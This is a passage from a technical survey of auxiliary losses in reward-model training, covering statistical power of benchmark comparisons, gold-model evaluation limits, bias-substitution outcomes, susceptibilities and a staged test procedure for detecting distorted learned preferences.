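| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The model in the top row is another group's published checkpoint, so differences from it may have other causes. But the trend continues across the three models that Hong and colleagues trained themselves. As with DIR's length penalty, accuracy fell on easy pairs and rose on hard ones, while the average stayed the same.

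Shifting all scores for a prompt equally could not do this, but changing weights shared across prompts could. Suppose the model adds 0.01 points per token. A prompt with responses of about 500 tokens then scores 4 points higher than one with responses of about 100. Batches contain different prompts, so their average scores vary, and the model can reduce that variation by relying less on length. The same coefficient also affects the gap between a long and a short response to one prompt. Centering would then weaken the preference for length, even without a length term in the penalty and whether or not people share that preference. Hong and colleagues did not test this possible explanation.

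Centering also assumes that the absolute level of the scores means nothing. If one prompt has two excellent answers, another has two dangerous ones, and the score gap is the same in both pairs, a model with perfectly centered pairs gives both pairs the same scores. This is harmless for ranking answers to one prompt, but it would make a safety cutoff like Llama 2's useless. A stricter version that centers every pair separately can contradict the rankings. If people prefer A to B and B to C, making each pair's scores sum to zero would force A and C to have the same score.

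In the experiments with a gold reward model, centering gave the best agreement with the gold preferences on new prompts and on responses from new models. A policy trained against the centered 8-billion-parameter reward model wrote responses averaging 1,337 in length, compared with 2,180 for the plain one. It also scored slightly higher on length-controlled AlpacaEval, at 9.0% against 8.4%.

Hong and colleagues also tried dividing each pair's score gap by $\sqrt{r(x,y^+)^2 + r(x,y^-)^2}$. The result can't exceed $\sqrt{2}$, so the model can't predict a preference probability above about 80%, even when one response is clearly better. This version did worse than the plain preference loss in every test with the gold model.

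## How to detect a distorted preference

Two comparisons can show whether an auxiliary loss has distorted the learned preferences. Comparing the reward model with an otherwise identical one trained without the loss shows what the loss changed, and comparing both with human judgment shows whether the change was an improvement. Tests on fixed pairs of responses take little compute and catch many distortions, but others appear only in the responses of a policy trained against the reward model.

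### A matched model without the auxiliary loss

The baseline should have λ = 0 and otherwise match the new model, with the same comparisons, backbone, reward head, number of training steps and tuning effort. Some experiments described earlier don't meet this standard. In GRM's main results, the baseline had a different reward head, and SMORM's baseline had less training data. If an auxiliary loss needs extra data, a second baseline should get the same data in another form, such as ratings converted into comparisons.

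Small gains need more test pairs than most benchmarks have. Suppose there are 2,000 test pairs, and on 10% of them exactly one of the two models is right. A one-point gain in accuracy then means that the new model is right on 110 of these 200 pairs and the baseline on 90. If neither model were really better, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √200, or about 14. The observed difference of 20 is therefore only about 1.4 standard errors. With 4,000 pairs the difference would be 40 and the standard deviation 20, which makes 2 standard errors. In general,

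$$z \approx \delta\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}$$

where $z$ is the number of standard errors, $\delta$ the gain in accuracy, $n$ the number of pairs and $d$ the share of pairs on which exactly one model is right.

Even a test with 4,000 pairs would detect a true one-point gain only about half the time, because the measured gain is as likely to fall below two standard errors as above. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 7,800 pairs. The formula also assumes independent pairs. RM-Bench's three styles turn each original pair into nine related pairs, so its effective sample size is closer to the number of original pairs.

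Repeating training with different random seeds shows how much a result varies between runs, which adding test pairs can't show. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues trained their baseline and reweighted models from five random seeds and compared the two within each seed. Overall RM-Bench accuracy changed by an average of −0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.4. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 points across seeds, so a one-point gain from a single pair of runs could easily be due to chance. On one slice of the benchmark, the standard deviation was about 9 points. With only five seeds, the average difference needs to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, rather than 2, to pass the usual 5% threshold.

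Another check is to train at several values of λ. If accuracy on some kind of pair moves steadily as λ increases, the auxiliary loss is probably the cause. The trend doesn't show whether the change is an improvement. In DIR's sweep, for example, accuracy shifted from easy pairs to hard ones. When a bias correction has made a policy worse, Lamparth and colleagues suggest sweeping the correction's strength. If a weaker version beats no correction, the original was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction has removed something that people value.

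### Slices and disputed pairs

Overall accuracy can hide large changes in opposite directions. The reweighting that Wang and colleagues tried left overall RM-Bench accuracy almost unchanged, but its effect varied widely by subject.

| Change in RM-Bench accuracy (points) | Easy pairs | Normal pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −25.0 | +1.1 | +36.0 |
| Code | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Mathematics | −11.4 | −2.2 | +13.7 |
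| Safety, request should be refused | −6.3 | +0.7 | +2.9 |
| Safety, request should be answered | −44.1 | −16.8 | +14.2 |
| Overall | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 |

The clearest damage is in the last safety row. These requests are acceptable, so the right response answers them and the wrong one is often a short refusal. Accuracy on easy pairs fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, which is close to chance. It also fell by 16.8 points on normal pairs, where both responses have the same style, so losing an unfair advantage from style can't explain the drop. The reweighting had almost no effect on code, even though the model started with a 44-point gap between easy and hard pairs.

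Small slices have the same sample-size problem. If the models again differ in correctness on 10% of pairs, accuracy on a slice of 200 pairs has to change by about 4.5 points to reach two standard errors. A developer who checks 20 slices should also expect roughly one to pass that threshold by chance. Choosing the slices in advance helps, as does repeating any surprising result on new pairs.

Slices show where the two models differ but not which one people would agree with, because the original labels may contain the bias in question. New human labels can settle this, and they are needed only for the pairs that the two models rank differently. When both models rank a pair the same way, they are both right or both wrong, so a new label can't change the difference between their accuracies. In the example with 2,000 pairs, this leaves 200 to relabel. The annotators should come from the population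 the model is meant to represent and shouldn't know which response each model chose. If they agree with the new model on 115 of the 200 pairs, its lead is about 2.1 standard errors.

The search for disputed pairs should go beyond the test set. In the earlier example, reward models with the coefficients (1.5, 0) and (0.5, 1.0) agreed on every pair where quality and detail differed by the same amount. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data might contain only such pairs. Sampling new responses from several policies and scoring them with both models takes little human effort, since people only need to judge the pairs on which the models disagree.

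### Why a gold reward model is weak evidence of fidelity

Gold reward models make these tests much cheaper, but they can't show whether the learned preferences match what people want. In GRM's optimization tests, the gold model labeled the comparisons used for training and then scored the policy's responses. SMORM's tests used the same gold model for the final evaluation. If the gold model favors a trait that people don't, that preference can enter the training labels and then count as an improvement in the results.

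The example of quality and detail shows how this can reverse a conclusion. Suppose people care only about quality, but the gold model's score is quality plus 0.5 times detail. The gold model then gives Response A 0.9 and Response B 0.8, although their qualities are 0.4 and 0.8. A proxy that perfectly copies the gold model selects A, and a proxy with an auxiliary loss that removes the preference for detail selects B. The auxiliary loss therefore lowers the selected response's gold score by 0.1 but raises its quality, which is all people care about, by 0.4.

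A distortion can look like an improvement when the gold model was trained on the same source of preferences as the proxy. The two models are likely to have picked up the same accidental patterns, so an auxiliary loss that strengthens one of those patterns would raise both scores. This is a concern for GRM and SMORM because what appears to be their gold model strongly favored elaborate answers on RM-Bench.

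Gold-model experiments are still useful for studying robustness because they can show whether a proxy trained on limited labels keeps tracking the source of those labels under optimization. For a claim about human preferences, the final judge should be a person, or at least a model that supplied neither the labels nor the training data. Lamparth and colleagues likewise recommend a judge that doesn't share the specification of the optimized reward.

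### Five outcomes of removing a bias

Lamparth and colleagues' *Reward Bias Substitution* explains why even a perfect judge isn't enough if it sees only a fixed set of responses. They consider a correction that makes a reward model rely less on one unwanted feature, such as length. They classify the result by comparing a policy optimized against the original reward with one optimized against the corrected reward, checking whether the true reward changed and whether the average level of any *other* unwanted feature did.

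| True reward | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The paper groups these cells into four regimes: success (with contaminated success as a variant), substitution, overcorrection and no effect. Its fifth regime is sensitivity to the data. The same correction may succeed when fitted to human judgments but fail when fitted to a language model's, because length is associated with different things in the two sets of judgments.

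Their main theorem is about the *audit distribution*, the fixed collection of prompts and responses on which a developer tests the reward model. It covers four situations that can produce identical scores on every measure computed from that collection, even when the tester knows the true reward. These situations lead to different outcomes: success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection.

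The proof uses responses with three features, here called length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone. The original reward model sums all three features, and the correction removes length. In the audit collection, the features vary independently. The four situations differ only in how the features correlate in the policy's responses before optimization.

If the features of those responses follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best policy for a reward with coefficients $c$ has average features

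$$\frac{\Sigma\, c}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The correction changes $c$ from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 1). It therefore shifts the average features by minus the first column of $\Sigma$, divided by $\beta$. With $\beta=1$ and variances of 1, the changes are:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
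|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

If this policy's longer responses tend to be better, discouraging length also discourages quality. The audit collection can't show this effect because length and quality are unrelated there.

The word "substitution" is misleading in this construction. The unwanted confidence falls in the third row, but this still qualifies as substitution because the definition includes any change. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, confidence would rise, which is closer to the word's ordinary meaning, and the theorem would still hold. A developer using the classification should therefore report the direction of each change as well as its size.

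The theorem also doesn't rule out useful fixed tests, because it applies only when the audit collection differs from the policy's own responses. If the collection comes from the policy before optimization, the developer can weight each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ to estimate what the optimized policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when optimization favors responses that the original policy rarely produces, which is also when overoptimization is most likely.

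Fixed tests predict policy results moderately well. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models trained on different amounts of label noise. Using other reward models as the ground truth, the experiment found a rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and policy quality of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. But a reward model with a higher test score doesn't always produce a better policy. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, a 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 96.6% on RewardBench and a 2-billion-parameter one scored 89.0%, while Llama policies trained on their labels scored 7.42 and 7.45 on MT-Bench, respectively.

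### Changes in the size of the scores

Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores, and changing that scale affects the policy in the same way as changing the KL penalty. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores on a fixed set of responses, with and without the correction.

The standard deviation of the scores may not be enough to detect distortion from a loss that changes their pattern. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update a reward model during policy training and add an entropy loss intended to widen the gaps between responses to the same prompt. Their formula first divides the scores by their standard deviation, so multiplying every gap by ten doesn't change the loss. The loss favors one response scoring far above the others, with the others scoring alike. For four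 responses, standardized scores of 1, 1, −1 and −1 have an entropy of 1.06, while 1.73 followed by three scores of −0.58 has an entropy of 0.79.

Removing this loss lowered the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 34.5% to 32.3%, so the loss may have helped. But Huang and colleagues report the reward model's accuracy only for the complete method. Measuring the accuracy of an otherwise identical reward model trained without the loss would show whether the loss erased real differences among the lower-scoring responses.

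### The test on optimized policies

In a second theorem, Lamparth and colleagues prove that measuring the two optimized policies is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the outcomes are defined by the change in true reward and the changes in the other features, but those changes are hard to measure.

The test requires someone to judge the true quality of the responses and someone to list the unwanted features. A good result rules out substitution only for the features on the list. Lamparth and colleagues recommend including at least length, expressed confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two starting policies from different model families. Measured changes are never exactly zero, so Lamparth and colleagues count a change only if it exceeds its statistical margin of error. A longer list produces more false alarms unless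 the developer corrects for the number of features.

Many auxiliary losses, such as text prediction, don't target a particular feature. The test still works for them because it needs only two policies, one trained against the λ = 0 model and one against the model with the auxiliary loss. Every feature on the list then counts as a possible side effect.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated substitution with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four seeds.

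| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, free-form answers | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

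The penalty shortened the responses, as intended, and did not visibly hurt performance on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. But with the stronger penalty, the policy answered fewer TriviaQA questions correctly and stated slightly higher confidence. Training without the penalty had neither effect, so the penalty was the cause. A developer who had checked only length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success. The measures of sycophancy showed no clear trend.

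The experiment is better evidence of harm than of substitution. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four-fifths of that growth came from lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues argue that shorter responses leave less room for hedging and that reward models score confident answers higher, but they didn't measure whether the policy earned more reward by sounding confident. The size of the accuracy drop is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the stronger penalty ran from 0.29 to 0.52.

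The experiment applied this penalty during policy training and left the reward model unchanged, so it doesn't test an auxiliary loss in reward model training. A reward model trained to ignore length would create a different incentive, because it would stop rewarding length without penalizing every token. The result still shows which side effects to look for.

### Published corrections under best-of-n

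In separate tests, Lamparth and colleagues did change the scores of reward models, by applying two published length corrections to five models after training. One, by Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), estimates the typical score at each length and subtracts it. The other, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), removes a direction associated with length from the model's final features. Each corrected model then picked the best of 64 responses from a small Llama policy.

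On AlpacaEval prompts, subtracting the typical score reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when responses to different prompts were pooled. But best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. In three of the five models, the correlation changed sign, from a preference for longer responses to a preference for shorter ones. The earlier two-prompt example showed that ODIN's batch-wide penalty has the same weakness, and this experiment confirms that the problem occurs in real reward models.

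The selected responses got better for some reward models and worse for others. With the first correction, length-controlled win rates against the uncorrected model ranged from 48.2% to 51.2%, and one model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The second correction won significantly more than half of the comparisons for four models but 46.2% for the fifth. Three people who worked on the second correction also co-wrote *Reward Bias Substitution*. These tests didn't measure other unwanted features, so it's unclear whether the failures were substitution or overcorrection.

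Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to meet the review's definition of success. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Twelve others, including ODIN, reported better policies but didn't measure enough side effects. The remaining 13, including DIR, didn't isolate the correction's effect on policy quality. Many of the methods may work, but the measurements needed to show it are missing. None of the 30 works measured changes in a policy's expressed confidence, which was the side effect in the GRPO experiment.

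### Gradients and susceptibilities

Measurements inside the model can help explain a change that other tests have found. The most common is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the preference loss and the auxiliary loss. It can show that the two losses interfere. But for the reasons given in the section on multi-task learning, it can't show whether the auxiliary loss corrects or distorts the learned preferences.

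Measuring the auxiliary loss's effect on particular pairs would be more informative. The inner product between the auxiliary gradient and the gradient of a pair's score gap predicts whether the next step will widen or narrow that gap. If the pair has a reliable human label, the sign of the inner product shows whether the auxiliary loss is helping or hurting. The prediction holds for only one small step, so a developer would have to repeat the measurement throughout training.

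*Susceptibilities* look beyond a single step. Wang and colleagues use them to estimate how the loss on some part of a benchmark would change if one training pair counted more:

1. Start from the trained reward model and make many slightly altered copies of its weights, using noisy training steps that keep the copies close to the original.
2. For each copy, record the loss on a benchmark slice, $\phi$, and the loss on one training pair, $\ell$, minus the average training loss, $L$.
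3. Compute the negative covariance of the two across the copies:

$$\chi = -\,\text{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell - L\big]$$

Suppose in three copies the pair's loss is 0.1 below, equal to and 0.1 above the average training loss, while the loss on hard pairs is 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. These losses rise and fall together, so the susceptibility is negative, about −0.007. Giving the pair more weight should therefore reduce the loss on hard pairs.

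Wang and colleagues computed this for 74,508 training pairs and used the results to reweight each pair. The weights correlated only weakly (−0.22) with the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses, so they reflected more than a penalty on long answers. The reweighting also helped explain the 44-point drop on safety requests. It reduced the influence of pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal, and a further experiment on those pairs confirmed that they were largely responsible for the drop.

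No one has yet applied this method to auxiliary losses, but the formula suggests how. Replacing the pair's loss in it with the auxiliary loss would give an estimate of how a small increase in λ affects each slice. The estimate might fail for large changes. In the existing experiment, the weights changed so much that 5.3% became negative, and the researchers swapped the labels on those pairs.

Susceptibilities can show what caused a change but not whether the change was right, because the developer has to choose which losses should rise or fall. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set that target and to measure the result. When they made the target more detailed, with separate goals for each subject, the change in overall RM-Bench accuracy improved from −0.4 to +1.7 points, but the change on RewardBench 2, which didn't define the target, worsened from −1.4 to −4.3 points. Evidently,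 fitting one benchmark more closely can make a model worse on another. Wang and colleagues also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, and they didn't train any policies.

### Scoring aligned and opposed pairs separately

A much simpler diagnostic is to split the test pairs by whether the preferred response has more or less of some feature. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* does this for five features. The table shows RewardBench results for FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3, before and after the correction that subtracts the typical score at each length.

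| Accuracy (%) by feature of the preferred response | More, before | Less, before | More, after | Less, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 95.1 | 77.9 | 93.5 | 86.0 |
| Number of paragraphs | 93.2 | 75.6 | 91.6 | 87.0 |
| Word overlap with the prompt | 79.5 | 82.5 | 87.6 | 86.4 |
| Exclamation marks | 90.8 | 71.1 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Bold text | 94.0 | 66.7 | 92.0 | 66.7 |

On RewardBench, the correction narrowed the gap for length and for several features it didn't target, and overall accuracy rose from 86.7% to 90.1%. On RM-Bench, however, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on easy pairs and rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on hard ones. The correction had reversed the model's preference from elaborate answers to plain ones. This reversal didn't show up on RewardBench because the pairs there differ in many ways besides length, while RM-Bench uses the same answers rewritten in different styles.

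The policy results were mixed too. A Llama policy trained on the corrected model's labels had a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval (43.1% against 37.8%) but a lower ordinary win rate (47.1% against 49.7%) and a lower MT-Bench score. Whether this counts as a fix depends on how much users want length for its own sake.

The paper's own method replaces the activity of neurons associated with these features with a constant. It avoided most of the trade-off, but for FsfairX it left the length gap unchanged at 17.2 points. Accuracy on pairs where the preferred response had fewer exclamation marks rose from 71.1% to 72.2%. The published percentages are consistent with a subset of 97 pairs, which would make this gain a single pair. For bold text, the percentages in the "less" column are consistent with a subset of only three pairs.

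Separate scores are good at exposing a bias that an average hides, and they require no extra computation. They can't detect a feature that nobody thought to list. They also don't show how large the gap should be, and it need not be zero, as explained in the discussion of DIR.

### A test procedure

The following order puts the cheaper tests first, so that a developer can reject a bad auxiliary loss before training a policy.

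1. Write down whose preferences the reward model should represent, what the auxiliary loss should change, and which features should not affect the score. Set aside test pairs that will play no part in choosing λ.
2. Train the model at λ = 0 and at several positive values, including very small ones, with at least five seeds each. Give every setting the same data and the same search over learning rates.
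3. Choose λ on separate validation pairs, then compare the chosen model with the λ = 0 model on the reserved pairs. Plan for at least 4,000 pairs if a one-point difference matters. Report the standard deviation of the scores as well as accuracy.
4. Break the results down by subject and by each listed feature, with separate scores for pairs in which the preferred response has more and less of it. Include pairs matched for style, where a drop in accuracy is hardest to excuse.
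5. Collect pairs that the two models rank differently, both from the test set and from new policy responses, and have people judge them. If people side with the λ = 0 model, reduce λ or drop the loss.
6. Run best-of-n selection with both reward models at several values of $n$, using starting policies from two model families. Measure every listed feature in the selected responses, along with length, confidence and sycophancy.
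7. Train policies against both reward models with the same algorithm, and compare them at similar distances from the starting policy. Have people judge the responses twice, once as written and once in pairs matched for length, because length may be part of what they value. If a model has to replace some of these judges, use one that didn't supply training labels.
8. If the policy is worse, repeat the policy test with smaller values of λ. Drop the loss if none of them beats λ = 0. If one does, or if only a side effect needs fixing, use gradients or susceptibilities to look for the cause, and then test the revised model on new pairs.
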